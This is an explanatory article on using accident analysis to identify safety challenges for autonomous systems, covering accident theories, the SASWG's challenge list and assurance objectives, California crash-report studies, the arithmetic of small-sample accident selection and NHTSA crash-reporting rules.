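# Accident analysis as a way to identify safety challenges in autonomous systems

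## Autonomous systems, hazards and accidents

Accident analysis is the study of why an accident happened. Engineers have long analysed accidents involving aircraft, ships, trains and chemical plants, and they now do the same for autonomous systems. These are machines, such as self-driving cars, drones and delivery robots, that make decisions or act without direct human control for at least part of their task. Studying a few accidents in depth may reveal problems that engineers have to solve for a whole class of these machines. The main alternative is to model a system and search the model for ways the system could cause harm, before anyone gets hurt.

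### The basic terms

A warehouse robot may carry shelves of goods through areas where people also walk. A person tells it which shelf to fetch, and the robot picks its own route and speed. It counts as an autonomous system even though people still do part of the work. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) describe a similar office robot that delivers small packages but relies on a person to load them safely. They note that autonomy often covers only some of a system's functions, or only some of its operating time.

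An *accident* is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, damage or another defined loss. An *incident* is an unplanned event that could have become an accident but caused little or no loss. If a warehouse robot rounds the end of an aisle and breaks a worker's ankle, that is an accident, but it would have been an incident had the worker rolled clear. The losses have to be defined beforehand. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) leaves that choice to the system's stakeholders, and its examples range from loss of life to loss of customer satisfaction. If the warehouse's owner counts an hour's stoppage as a loss, a near miss that halts work for an hour is also an accident.

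A *hazard* is a system state that can lead to an accident under some environmental conditions. Here the hazard is that the robot is moving towards a person who is nearer than its stopping distance. The person may still step aside and avoid harm. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant that releases radioactive material. Engineers can control the release but not the wind, which partly determines whether anyone dies. "Brake failure" does not count as a hazard because it is a possible cause of one, and neither does "aircraft in flight", because an aircraft has to fly to do its job.

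The broken ankle also has *causal factors*, the technical, human or organisational conditions, decisions and events that contributed to it. Perhaps the robot's software learned to recognise people from pictures of people standing up. Perhaps a manager had raised the speed limit to clear a backlog of orders. These factors are specific to one warehouse, whereas a *safety challenge* is a general problem that engineers must solve before they can show that a class of autonomous systems is safe. For example, makers of cars and farm machines also face the challenge of showing that a learned detector will recognise people in postures missing from its training pictures. In 2018, the UK's Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG) worked on a list of such challenges, using a small set of accidents as one of its sources.

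Before the robot starts work, its makers may have to present a *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument might rest on claims about the detector, the brakes, the floor and the training of staff, each supported by test results or records. The stated use matters because hazards depend on it. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Safety of Autonomy* that a humanoid robot in a retirement home has different hazards from one in a factory, even if the two robots are physically the same.

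### Working back from an event, or forward from a description

Accident analysis starts from an event and works back to the reasons for it. In the warehouse accident, the investigator has an injured worker, the robot's logs and the shift roster. *Hazard analysis* starts from a description of a system, which may be only drawings and an account of who controls what, and looks for ways the system could cause harm. Leveson and Thomas describe two methods based on the same theory, CAST for accidents that have happened and STPA for systems still in development.

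Accident analysis starts from harm that has occurred, so the analyst knows that at least one path to harm is real, but it can't begin until an accident happens. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson argued that this wait was becoming harder to accept, because the losses from single accidents were growing and technology was changing faster than the engineering methods meant to keep it safe. Hazard analysis can begin before a system is built, working from a description of it. However, that description may not match the system later deployed, and the analyst may not have anticipated the environment it operates in.

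In both kinds of work, people rely on some theory of how accidents happen, whether or not they state it. Leveson warns that such a theory can act as a filter, influencing which data investigators collect and which factors they accept as causes.

### Three views of how accidents happen

The oldest theory still in wide use treats an accident as a chain of events. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes Heinrich's 1931 domino model as five falling pieces: a person's social environment and ancestry, a fault of the person, an unsafe act or condition, the accident and the injury. Engineers draw similar chains for equipment. For example, moisture enters a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts at its operating pressure, and fragments injure someone nearby. To prevent the accident, they remove a link or put a barrier between two links. But someone has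 to choose the links. In 1995 an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia. A pilot who wanted a radio beacon named Rozo had typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon and turned the aircraft towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of that step, including haste in the cockpit, a chart that did not match the computer's database, poor training and the lack of an international standard. Each fully explains the sequence, so the facts do not determine which one an investigator should call the root cause.

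The psychologist James Reason shifted attention from operators to the organisation behind them. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, separated active failures, which are errors and violations with an immediate bad effect, from latent failures, which are decisions whose harmful effects stay dormant until local factors trigger them. A well-defended system has several layers of protection, and an accident occurs only when failures get through all of them. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open because of an oversight by a crew that was overworked, understaffed and under pressure from managers to keep to a tight schedule. Reason later called such disasters organisational accidents. He also cited a study of 180 event reports from nuclear power plants, which found 387 root causes, and calculated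 that operators had initiated only about 8% of them. The paper's most useful idea for drawing general lessons from a few cases is its distinction between types and tokens. Deficient training is a type of failure, and the many unsafe acts it can produce are its tokens. Reason thought that correcting tokens one by one was futile, but that correcting the type could remove many of them together.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that accidents can happen even when no component fails. Her example is a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of both catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told to make the computer leave all controls unchanged and sound an alarm if any fault occurred in the plant. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer did so. But catalyst had just entered the reactor, and the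 computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. More reliable parts would not have helped, because every part worked as designed. Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. A system needs constraints on its behaviour, such as a minimum level of cooling for a given amount of catalyst, and accidents happen when nothing adequately enforces them.

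An investigator could apply any of these views to the broken ankle. A chain would run from the missed detection to the late braking to the collision. Someone who follows Reason would look at the raised speed limit, and at whoever chose the training pictures months before. Someone who follows Leveson would ask why neither the software nor the managers kept the robot at a safe distance from people. Leveson and Thomas regard the chain as a special case of their wider model, which seems right for a corroding tank, where a chain is an adequate explanation. The "Swiss cheese" picture of Reason's theory shows holes in successive slices that happen to line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticises this picture for assuming that failures are random. That objection applies more to the picture than to Reason's 1990 paper, which traces latent failures chiefly to decisions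 by senior managers.

A more serious worry, which Reason raised himself, is that the theory is of little use for prevention if investigators can recognise latent failures only after an accident, and only for that one system. Leveson's own complaint about arbitrary stopping points also applies in part to the broader views, since an inquiry that takes in managers, regulators and lawmakers still has to stop somewhere. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, compared eight methods and recommended AcciMap, which maps contributing factors from equipment up to government. They also noted that it has no built-in scheme for classifying those factors, which raises doubts about whether different analysts would reach the same result.

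### What air crash investigators worked out

Aviation has drawn general lessons from accidents for more than a century. Macrae (2021), in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, dates the first independent air crash investigation to 1912 and the founding of the UK's investigation body to 1915. The investigators, nicknamed "tin kickers", examine the wreckage, explain the crash and recommend changes, but leave blame and liability to others. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, explains that this separation matters because people and companies hide information when they expect punishment for sharing it. Aviation therefore bars the punitive use of data that they share for safety. Investigators can also draw on flight recorders, while airlines monitor routine flights for small deviations and collect staff reports of near misses, so much of the knowledge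 comes from flights on which nobody was hurt. Kroll and colleagues quote an industry saying that "checklists are written in blood", meaning that checklists pass on lessons from past crashes to pilots who may never have heard of those crashes.

Macrae wants the same for artificial intelligence, and contrasts it with what he calls Blade Runner governance, after the film in which agents hunt down and destroy rogue androids. Under this style of governance, officials look for the one deviant part, punish it and measure it against a fixed standard, all in secret. Macrae already sees signs of this in the readiness to blame individual human operators when a complex system fails. Tin kickers study the whole system, from the technology up to its regulation. They try to understand why people's actions made sense at the time, and they involve everyone concerned but make the final decision on their findings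 themselves.

Autonomous systems also merit this kind of investigation because most of them are new. Macrae argues that they have not yet failed in many of the ways they could, so collective memory and formal models are unlikely to contain all the warning signs. Competing firms also tend not to share what they learn. Macrae's proposals include event recorders in the machines, shared safety data, and independent investigators who do not assign blame.

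The case for accident analysis rests on an imperfect analogy. Recommendations help only if someone acts on them, and Macrae reports that Tesla did not even acknowledge those US federal investigators made after a fatal crash in 2016. When Stanton and colleagues wrote, the UK had investigation branches for air, sea and rail but none for roads, where about 1,700 people died each year, compared with nine at sea in 2017. Because a road branch could not study every death, they suggested that it investigate collisions with several deaths and the kinds that keep recurring. A lesson about an aircraft type can also apply many times because the type may fly for decades, whereas a robot may receive new software before investigators have finished their report.

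### Why autonomy strains established practice

Safety engineers disagree about how far their traditional methods apply to autonomous systems. McDermid and colleagues hold that the basic principles, such as searching for single points of failure, still apply, but that engineers need additional methods. The SCSWG's *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems* (2026) states that traditional tools cannot adequately analyse the complex systems now in use, because these behave in ways that studying their parts separately cannot explain. The guidance was published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, the UK body to which the SASWG belongs. The two positions partly overlap, since the SCSWG accepts that new tools may add to the old ones as well as replace them.

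Open surroundings account for part of the difficulty. London's Docklands Light Railway is an autonomous system with a good safety record, but physical barriers limit people's access to the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. City streets are not controlled in this way, and according to Hawkins and colleagues, the set of situations that could arise there is too large to specify in full. Developers instead specify the conditions in which the machine is to work and derive scenarios from those, but they can miss details. For example, a developer who lists "doors" among the features of an office may overlook that some sensors, including laser-based lidar, cannot detect a translucent one. Developers do not analyse or guard against situations they have not listed, and may first learn of them from an accident.

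Learned components add a different difficulty because nobody states their objective directly. Engineers normally write down what a part must do and then check that it does it. With machine learning, developers instead give a system examples of a task until it can perform the task on new data. If the warehouse robot misses a kneeling worker, there may be no faulty line of code to find. Traditional risk calculations also suit software poorly. They combine the failure probabilities of separate parts, which requires that failures occur at random, and Leveson and Thomas object that software does not meet this assumption. Nobody can predict exactly when a bearing will wear out, but flawed software can make the same mistake every time the same conditions return.

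Older practice depends on engineers finishing a design and showing that it is safe before they put it into service. Macrae describes how autonomous systems blur those stages, because companies test unfinished versions in public places and continue to train and revise them in use. A company's rules for technical experiments may be inadequate for large-scale operation among the public, and regulators may have no rules for this mixture of testing and operation. A safety case for the warehouse robot could be sound in March but out of date by June because the robot has been updated.

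People still have a role in these systems, but their work changes. Reason observed in 1990 that operators of highly automated plants spent much of their time watching for something to go wrong. Leveson added that sharing control between people and automation was producing new kinds of error, such as confusion about which mode a machine is in. Macrae argues more broadly that autonomy shifts human work to those who design, supervise and maintain the machine, and that these people remain a source of both risk and safety. The hardest arrangement may be shared autonomy, in which a person and an automated system divide control or hand it to each other. McDermid and colleagues suggest that cars with shared autonomy may pose higher risks than more highly automated ones, because it is difficult for a person to supervise a machine and take over from it.

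## How the Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group used accidents

In May 2016, a Tesla partly under automated control hit a lorry in a fatal crash near Williston, Florida. Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2018) cited this crash in *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety* when explaining why the Safety-Critical Systems Club had set up the SASWG. They wrote that the public had seen one of the risks of shared autonomy, and that autonomous systems were starting to have accidents just as companies were putting great effort and money into building them.

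*SCSC Autonomous Systems Safety Working Group* (Alexander, 2018) described how the group would operate. Anyone interested could join. Members would meet three or four times a year, update their guidance annually and disband when the group was no longer needed, most likely because formal standards had caught up. They would write for all industries, because many of the underlying problems seemed similar even where the standards differed. Learning from accidents depends on the same judgement, since a shipbuilder can learn from a car crash only if ships and cars share the underlying problem.

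### Four sources for one list

Before writing guidance, the group had to decide what to cover. It published a list of topics, *Safety-Related Challenges for Autonomous Systems*, on 26 January 2018. According to the abstract, a challenge may be significant because, for example, it applies to a range of autonomous systems, matters in several industries, or is likely to take considerable effort to resolve. Members therefore could not simply copy findings from an accident report, because a fault peculiar to one model of car would probably meet none of these criteria.

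According to the online textbook page *Safety*, the group drew on four sources: experts' opinions on the high-level issues in their domains, a set of modelled example systems with their possible uses, an analysis of the control software in autonomous systems, and an analysis of "a small but representative set of accidents".

The page gives no reason for combining these sources, but presumably the group did so because each can reveal problems that the others miss. In a warehouse, for example, an expert might know that staff take short cuts through the robots' area at the end of a shift. Someone modelling the robots might notice that two of them could block a fire exit while each waits for the other to move, even if this has never happened. Someone studying the control software might find that a robot keeps rolling for a second after it loses its position on the map. The group could learn from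 an accident which of these problems had hurt someone, and perhaps discover one that nobody had considered.

Neither the abstract nor the textbook page names the accidents or gives their number, the method of analysis or the group's reasons for choosing them. The Tesla crash may be one of them, since three members discussed it in a paper they presented eleven days after the list came out, but they did not link it to the set. A handful of accidents cannot reflect how often each kind occurs, so the group probably used "representative" to mean that the set covered the main kinds of system, setting and cause.

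### Challenges in the air, on the road, in defence and at sea

The textbook page summarises sixteen challenges, in its own wording, under four domains.

| Domain | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Air | Long-established rules that do not draw on experience with autonomous control software; communication with air traffic control; risks from third-party systems; reliance on external systems such as satellite navigation; loss of the pilot's senses as a check on the aircraft |
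| Automotive | Driver readiness; connections with other vehicles and the surroundings; monitoring of behaviour throughout a vehicle's life; updates to behaviour; too much faith in simulation |
| Defence | Conflict between the mission and safety; testing and evaluation, including whether people trust the methods |
| Maritime | Long communication paths; little monitoring infrastructure; weather; hostile adversaries |

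In aviation, for example, removing the pilot also removes the pilot's senses. Pilots get to know their aircraft and may notice an odd vibration or a burning smell that no instrument measures. Without a pilot, the software may fail to recognise a developing fault unless engineers have anticipated it and fitted a suitable sensor.

A car may drive itself for an hour and then need its driver to take over within seconds. The driver has to be alert, able to take control and aware of the handover. Alexander and colleagues considered this much harder in an emergency. They quoted a German government ethics commission that wanted manufacturers to design highly automated cars so that drivers would almost never face an abrupt handover.

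In defence, a machine's mission can conflict with safety. For example, an uncrewed aircraft carrying blood to a field hospital might develop an engine fault near a village. It may crash into houses if it flies on, but patients may die if it turns back. According to the textbook page, such a conflict can compromise both the mission and safety while the system is deciding what to do.

A ship far from land may have only a slow or unreliable link to its operators, and few shore stations can observe it. It therefore has to operate safely on its own while the link is poor. A car in difficulty can often pull over, but a ship that stops in a storm is still exposed to the waves.

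The page groups the challenges by domain, but several apply to other domains too. For example, drones also lose contact with their operators, and warehouse robots also receive updates. This overlap fits the group's interest in problems that several industries share.

The page does not link any of the sixteen challenges to one of the four sources, so readers can only guess which came from accidents. The air traffic control challenge concerns digital channels that autonomous aircraft will probably need, which suggests it came from experts or modelled systems. Too much faith in simulation is a weakness in how developers gather evidence, and an expert could have pointed it out without any crash. Driver readiness is the challenge most likely to have come from an accident, given what Alexander and colleagues wrote about the Tesla. But the German commission had already raised the problem in 2017,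 and any car engineer in the group could have done the same. The 2018 exercise is therefore evidence that experienced safety engineers thought accidents worth including, but much weaker evidence that accidents revealed challenges the other three sources would have missed.

### Examples before generalities

Alexander and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the group's members had seen earlier initiatives fail, often "drowning in a mire of complexity or vague generality", and therefore preferred to work from examples, even fictitious and overly simple ones. The group declined to define "autonomous" or to separate it from "automatic", and concentrated on systems for which engineers found it hard to make a convincing safety argument. It expected engineers to find solutions for particular tasks and environments first, and to generalise only after solving many special cases. The group could still look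 for widely shared challenges, because a problem may be general even if its early solutions each apply only to a particular task or environment.

An accident suits this way of working because it involves a particular machine in a particular place, though Alexander and colleagues do not give that as a reason for studying accidents. Their main example is an invented medical imaging system, in which a neural network analyses a scan and then requests another, starts a treatment with unpleasant side effects or gives the all-clear. None of these actions is always safe. Unnecessary treatment harms a healthy patient, a false all-clear leaves a sick one untreated, and a repeat scan may delay treatment that someone needs. The network stops learning once it is in use, so the same image always leads to the same diagnosis. Alexander and colleagues admit that the case is unrealistically simple, but if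 engineers cannot show that this system is safe, they may have little chance of doing so for self-driving cars or robot surgeons.

Alexander and colleagues used the example to sort problems into three levels of difficulty. Some problems are nearly solved. For instance, engineers need to check that a hospital's scans resemble those used to train and test the network. A new scanner might change the images, the disease might become more common, or the relationship between an image and the correct diagnosis might change. Techniques exist for detecting all these shifts, but engineers still have to work out how to apply them adequately when lives depend on the result.

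Challenges at the middle level have several competing approaches, none of which is clearly the best. Alexander and colleagues placed driver readiness at this level, along with the problem of deciding how independent a network's validation data must be from its training data. They also knew of no generally accepted list of typical machine learning errors and ways to detect and correct them. Accident investigators could contribute to such a list, but only as fast as accidents happened.

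The hardest problems may have no solution. A system that keeps learning in use can pick up harmful behaviour after its developers have finished testing it. Self-driving cars from competing manufacturers may each be safe alone but dangerous in combination. Alexander and colleagues found a precedent outside safety, in financial markets, where simple trading algorithms can together cause a flash crash. Road accidents of this kind would have provided little to study in 2018, because few such cars were sharing the roads.

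The working group thought that solving only the easiest problems would probably not let anyone safely deploy anything of note. It thought that also solving the middle level of problems would probably let society deploy a range of useful systems.

### Why accumulated mileage is weak evidence

Alexander and colleagues also discussed proposed solutions that they considered invalid. The most prominent was to run self-driving cars on the road until they had driven enough miles to give statistical evidence of safety. They objected that such evidence has no internal structure. Ten million miles are evidence for the safety of the car as a whole, but nobody can assign some of them to the brakes and others to the pedestrian detector. If the manufacturer changes the detector, nobody can tell which miles still count, and Alexander and colleagues conclude that none do. Any realistic manufacturer keeps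 changing its cars, so it would repeatedly have to start again from zero miles. Many of the miles are also "boring", whereas the behaviour that matters most for safety occurs in rare emergencies.

The conclusion is slightly too strong, because few people would discard the whole record over a change as minor as new seat fabric. But an engineer who wants to count the earlier miles as evidence after changing the detector needs a separate argument, which total mileage cannot provide, that the new version is at least as good in dangerous situations.

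Accident analysis, unlike mileage, can link evidence to a specific part of the design. If an investigator traces a crash to a detector that ignored a kneeling person, engineers know what to check again after an update. However, one crash does not show how often such crashes happen, which is what people hoped to learn from the mileage.

Alexander and colleagues also accepted that a system's explanations of its decisions, if given in human terms, can help people investigate an accident. However, nobody could inspect enough explanations, across enough situations, to become confident in the system's overall behaviour.

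### From challenges to assurance objectives

The group next wrote objectives that developers should achieve and support with evidence when they argue that a system is safe. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2019) was the first edition, published as a draft for discussion. It covered only computation, meaning the learned algorithm together with its data, software and hardware. To organise the objectives, the group surveyed six published frameworks, chose a slightly extended version of one, and checked that it left out nothing significant from the others. Members then compared their objectives with a 1996 list of requirements for neural networks in safety-critical applications and a 2018 analysis of gaps in a car safety standard.

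Accidents had no visible part in this process. The edition's 55 references do not include any accident reports or the 2018 challenges document. That document may still have influenced the group, since its stated purpose was to set the scope of the guidance. Some of its concerns do return, such as the need for developers to protect against shifts between training data and operational data and to identify typical errors. But Alexander and colleagues had illustrated both problems with their invented medical system, so the overlap is not a sign that accidents shaped the objectives. The guidance's clearest connection with accidents is that an algorithm should support analysis after a future incident.

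Every objective had a match in both of the older documents except those on adaptation, which concern how developers control changes to an algorithm after its first use. Alexander and colleagues attributed this gap to the age of the 1996 list and to the car standard's focus on a single product release. Their explanation is plausible, but these objectives still had the least outside support, and they address the same problem that makes mileage such weak evidence.

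The group also left out staff competence and other organisation-wide matters because it held that companies should handle them through their existing safety management. This kept the guidance focused on autonomy, but it limits what accidents could contribute. An investigator who follows Reason or Leveson would look for causes such as the managers' decision to raise the warehouse robot's speed limit, but the objectives would not cover them.

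In 2020 the group extended the objectives to cover how a system's parts combine to tolerate faults, and what the whole machine should and should not do. It then applied the objectives to several projects and made some changes as a result in SASWG (2022). For example, it clarified an objective about defining acceptably safe behaviour and dropped another that the clarification made unnecessary. The group said in the same edition that the objectives were still much better justified in theory than in practice, and that it did not yet consider them "proven through use".

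McDermid and colleagues object instead that the Club's guidelines are one of several general frameworks that mostly lack objective criteria for judging whether a developer has complied. The group had chosen from the start to set objectives without prescribing how to meet them. In 2022 it also acknowledged that it sometimes used words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" so that the guidance could apply widely, and it expected developers to justify their own interpretations. The same guidance can therefore be used for a car or a medical scanner, but two developers could follow it and reach quite different standards.

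By 2024 the group was more confident. It explained in supporting material for the series, SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024), that it had left the comparisons with other guidance out of later editions because "confidence in the content of that document has been established". Agreement with other guidance justifies only some of that confidence, since several documents can share the same omission. The fourth edition, SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), appears to be the latest. Its abstract repeats the aims and scope of the 2022 edition and contains no results from practical use. In May 2026, however, the group's web page, SCSC's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group*, still presented the 2022 edition as its guidance and described it as a first step towards recognised good practice.

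## Choosing a small set of accidents

The working group did not publish its method for picking accidents, so engineers who want to repeat the exercise need their own. The first difficulty is that investigators have explained few accidents thoroughly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, can open a "special crash investigation" into a collision. Its records list only 46 of these for Tesla's self-driving and driver-assistance technology in the past decade, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*.

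Tracing deep causes also takes a long time. An investigator can confirm in a day that a warehouse robot hit a worker's ankle. Finding out who chose the robot's training images, and why nobody questioned the choice, may take months of interviews and document requests. In a year, an analyst could perhaps trace five accidents back to managers' decisions, or sort five hundred by type of collision.

Five well-explained accidents are usually more useful for listing safety challenges than five hundred that are explained less well. One well-explained accident is enough to show that a kind of problem exists, and a second with the same causes adds little. Estimating how often the problem occurs requires the larger set.

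### Studies of many crash reports

California requires companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report collisions, and it publishes the reports. Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, analysed all 26 reports from September 2014 to March 2017, of which Google had filed 22. They found that 62% were rear-end collisions, nearly always with the self-driving car in front. The self-driving cars had one accident per 42,000 miles, compared with one per 500,000 miles for conventional cars. This comparison is unfair to self-driving cars because two of the 26 reports list no damage to either vehicle, while ordinary drivers often don't report minor damage.

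Favarò and colleagues also listed a "contributing factor" for each accident, which in 22 of the 26 was the other vehicle's manoeuvres. This identifies who drove into whom but does not explain why so many drivers misjudged the car ahead. Favarò and colleagues suggested that the technology was preventing most other types of collision, leaving rear-end crashes as the main problem. Another possibility is that self-driving cars slow down or hesitate in ways that following drivers do not expect.

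In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Banerjee, Jha and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. They studied 144 cars that drove 1,116,605 autonomous miles in California between September 2014 and November 2016. The cars had 42 accidents and 5,328 disengagements, which are occasions when control passes from the software to the test driver. The researchers converted the scanned reports to text, matched phrases to a dictionary of faults, and attributed 64% of the disengagements to machine learning.

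Most disengagements ended safely, so that figure is not the share of accidents that machine learning caused. The figure also depends on how the researchers classified the companies' descriptions. For example, they counted "Disengage for a recklessly behaving road user" as a fault in machine learning or design, although the company had blamed the road user.

Banerjee and colleagues learned more about causes by reading two accident reports closely. In one, a self-driving car's software planned to give way to a pedestrian crossing at a junction, but the car did not stop. The test driver took over and braked, and a vehicle changing lanes behind ran into the car. In the other, a self-driving car stopped before a right turn, then crept forward so that its sensors could view the cross traffic. The driver behind assumed that it was completing the turn, moved off too and hit it. The other driver was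 legally at fault in both crashes, but Banerjee and colleagues judged that the self-driving car had a significant share of the responsibility. Favarò and colleagues' table would presumably list both crashes under the other vehicle's manoeuvres.

The two teams' accident counts also differ, even though both teams used the same state's records for overlapping periods. Most of the gap comes from GM Cruise, which has 14 accidents in one study and two in the other.

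By January 2024 there were far more reports. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, collected 615 and kept the 322 that involved two parties and a car in autonomous mode. If they applied the autonomous-mode condition strictly, they may have excluded crashes in which the test driver had just taken over, which are especially relevant to shared autonomy. They then sorted the crashes using an NHTSA list of 36 pre-crash scenarios, defined mainly by how the vehicles were moving just before impact. Their automatic sorting rules were 98.1% accurate.

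The crashes fell into 24 of the 36 types. The five rear-end types accounted for 191 crashes, including 105 in which the vehicle in front had stopped. Another 17 were junction crashes between vehicles travelling in different directions. Four types occurred only once, including a collision with a pedestrian.

For the three most common types of rear-end crash, Li and colleagues looked for features of the surroundings that tended to occur with each type. They found that when a self-driving car had stopped at a traffic signal near a junction, 97% of the crashes were of the "lead vehicle stopped" type, which is almost true by definition. They attempted a causal analysis only for the 17 junction crashes, out of 322 crashes in the study, because the rear-end reports contained few details of how the collision had developed. The main causes they identified were habitual violations and expectations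 of certain behaviour from others.

Large collections still help in choosing a few accidents, because they show which types of crash occur and which are common. They can also reveal uncommon types that deserve attention. For example, about 40% of the junction crashes caused moderate or severe damage to the self-driving car, compared with about 17% of all 322 crashes.

### Criteria for a varied set

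A sample is statistically representative if its proportions match those of the population it comes from. A representative sample of five from Li and colleagues' 322 crashes would include about three rear-end collisions. An insurer estimating next year's repair bills would want a representative sample, preferably a much larger one, but an engineer looking for safety challenges would probably learn little from a third rear-end collision and would do better with accidents that differ in system, setting and cause. Proportional sampling across cars, ships, drones and warehouse robots is hardly possible anyway, because there is no common register of their accidents.

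An analyst could choose accidents by the following criteria.

| Criterion | What to look for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System | Different machines, with different divisions of work between people and software | A weakness of one product can look like a general problem |
| Setting | Different surroundings, such as streets, open water and workplaces | The same design can meet different hazards |
| Suspected cause | A mix of technical, human and organisational factors | Accidents with similar causes repeat the same lesson |
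| Evidence | A finished independent investigation that used recorded data | Thin reports rarely reach deep causes |
| Outcome | Some incidents as well as serious accidents | Luck often decides whether anyone gets hurt |
| Relevance | A design or working practice still in use | Engineers may already have solved the problem |

Someone studying mobile robots with room for five cases might choose the broken ankle in the warehouse, a car crash during a handover to the driver, a survey boat that ran aground after losing its link to shore, a drone that fell because of a maintenance error, and a near miss between a delivery robot and a wheelchair user.

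Choosing accidents by cause is difficult because the analyst does not yet know the causes, so it is more practical to choose in two rounds. The first round can use the system and setting, which are obvious from the start, and any cause given in an official report. If closer study shows that two of the accidents have much the same causes, the analyst can replace one of them in the second round.

The criteria can also conflict. Requiring a finished investigation favours fatal accidents and, in countries with investigation branches for air and sea but not for roads, accidents involving aircraft and ships. Incidents are especially easy to overlook. In 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 58 cases in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using self-driving technology. The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that these led to more than a dozen crashes and fires, so many of the 58 apparently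 ended without a collision. An analyst who considers only crashes would leave those cases out, although a car that runs a red light at an empty junction may have the same fault as one that hits somebody.

Analysts should write down their selection criteria before they read the candidate accidents closely, and record which accidents they reject and why. Otherwise, someone who already believes that driver inattention is the main problem can pick five accidents that illustrate it, and readers will have no way to tell that the selection was biased.

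### What a small set can miss

If a causal pattern, such as a driver failing to notice a request to take over, appears in a share p of all accidents, the chance that a randomly chosen accident lacks it is 1 − p. If the analyst chooses n accidents independently at random, the chance that all of them lack the pattern is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one includes it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

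| Accidents chosen | Pattern in 20% of accidents | Pattern in 5% | Pattern in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% | 18% |
| 59 | over 99% | 95% | 45% |

A random sample of five accidents will probably include a pattern that appears in a fifth of all accidents, but probably not one that appears in a twentieth. For a 95% chance of including the rarer pattern, the analyst needs 59 accidents, far too many for most teams to study in depth.

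The formula also shows that a small sample can easily lack a common pattern. If a pattern appeared in 45% of all accidents, a random sample of five would still not include it about 5% of the time. So when none of the five contains a pattern, an analyst can say with 95% confidence only that it appears in less than about 45% of all accidents.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the analyst always recognises the pattern. If the analyst recognises it in only half the accidents where it is present, studying five accidents gives a 41% chance of finding a pattern that occurs in 20% of accidents. Investigating each accident thoroughly can therefore matter as much as studying more of them, since doubling the set to ten doesn't help if the analyst becomes half as likely to recognise the pattern in each one.

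The formula no longer applies when the analyst chooses accidents deliberately, which can make a rare cause more likely to appear in the set. If a cause were present in all 17 junction crashes that Li and colleagues counted and in no others, it would be present in about 5% of all the crashes. Five crashes chosen at random would have a 24% chance of including it, while a varied set that reserves a place for a junction crash would be certain to include it.

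Choosing a varied set can also reduce the chance of including a common cause. If a cause is present in a third of the rear-end crashes and in no others, it is present in about 20% of the 322, and five crashes chosen at random would include it 67% of the time. A varied set might contain only one rear-end crash, which would reduce the chance to 33%. Including a second would raise it to 56%. An analyst who has reliable counts should therefore consider including more than one crash of the most common type, even though this makes the set less varied.

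How well a small set of accidents reveals safety challenges depends largely on whether the features used to choose it are related to causes. Accidents involving a drone, a ship and a car differ in vehicle type, but all three could stem from lost communications. Publicity is a particularly poor guide because newspapers favour accidents that involve deaths or famous companies. A weakness that has so far caused only minor damage will not appear in a set of famous fatal crashes, however large the set is. Some patterns do not appear in accident records at all, so no method of choosing accidents can find them.

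### Where the evidence comes from

The most detailed public evidence usually comes from independent safety boards. The US board, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends ways to prevent similar ones. It often works with the manufacturer, which may be the only organisation able to interpret the machine's data, but it reaches its own findings.

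Reports to regulators cover many more crashes in much less depth. Before 2021, US manufacturers had to report a death only if somebody claimed that a defect was involved, and the reports did not identify which vehicles had automated driving, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. That year, NHTSA ordered named companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automation. The current rules, in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and run until April 2028.

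The order sets different reporting rules for Level 2 systems and automated driving systems. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but a person must supervise it constantly. An automated driving system, at Levels 3 to 5, can do all the driving in at least some conditions. For both, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days of learning about them. This rule applies if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, companies must also report crashes in which a vehicle was towed away within five days, and many lesser crashes monthly, including any likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage.

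Earlier versions of the order were stricter. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, but NHTSA found that its own follow-up often did not begin for several days. Companies also had to report Level 2 crashes that led only to a tow-away, and Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, criticised the agency for dropping that requirement. Studies of shared autonomy could now miss relevant crashes, because a botched handover at moderate speed might wreck a car without setting off an airbag or sending anyone to hospital.

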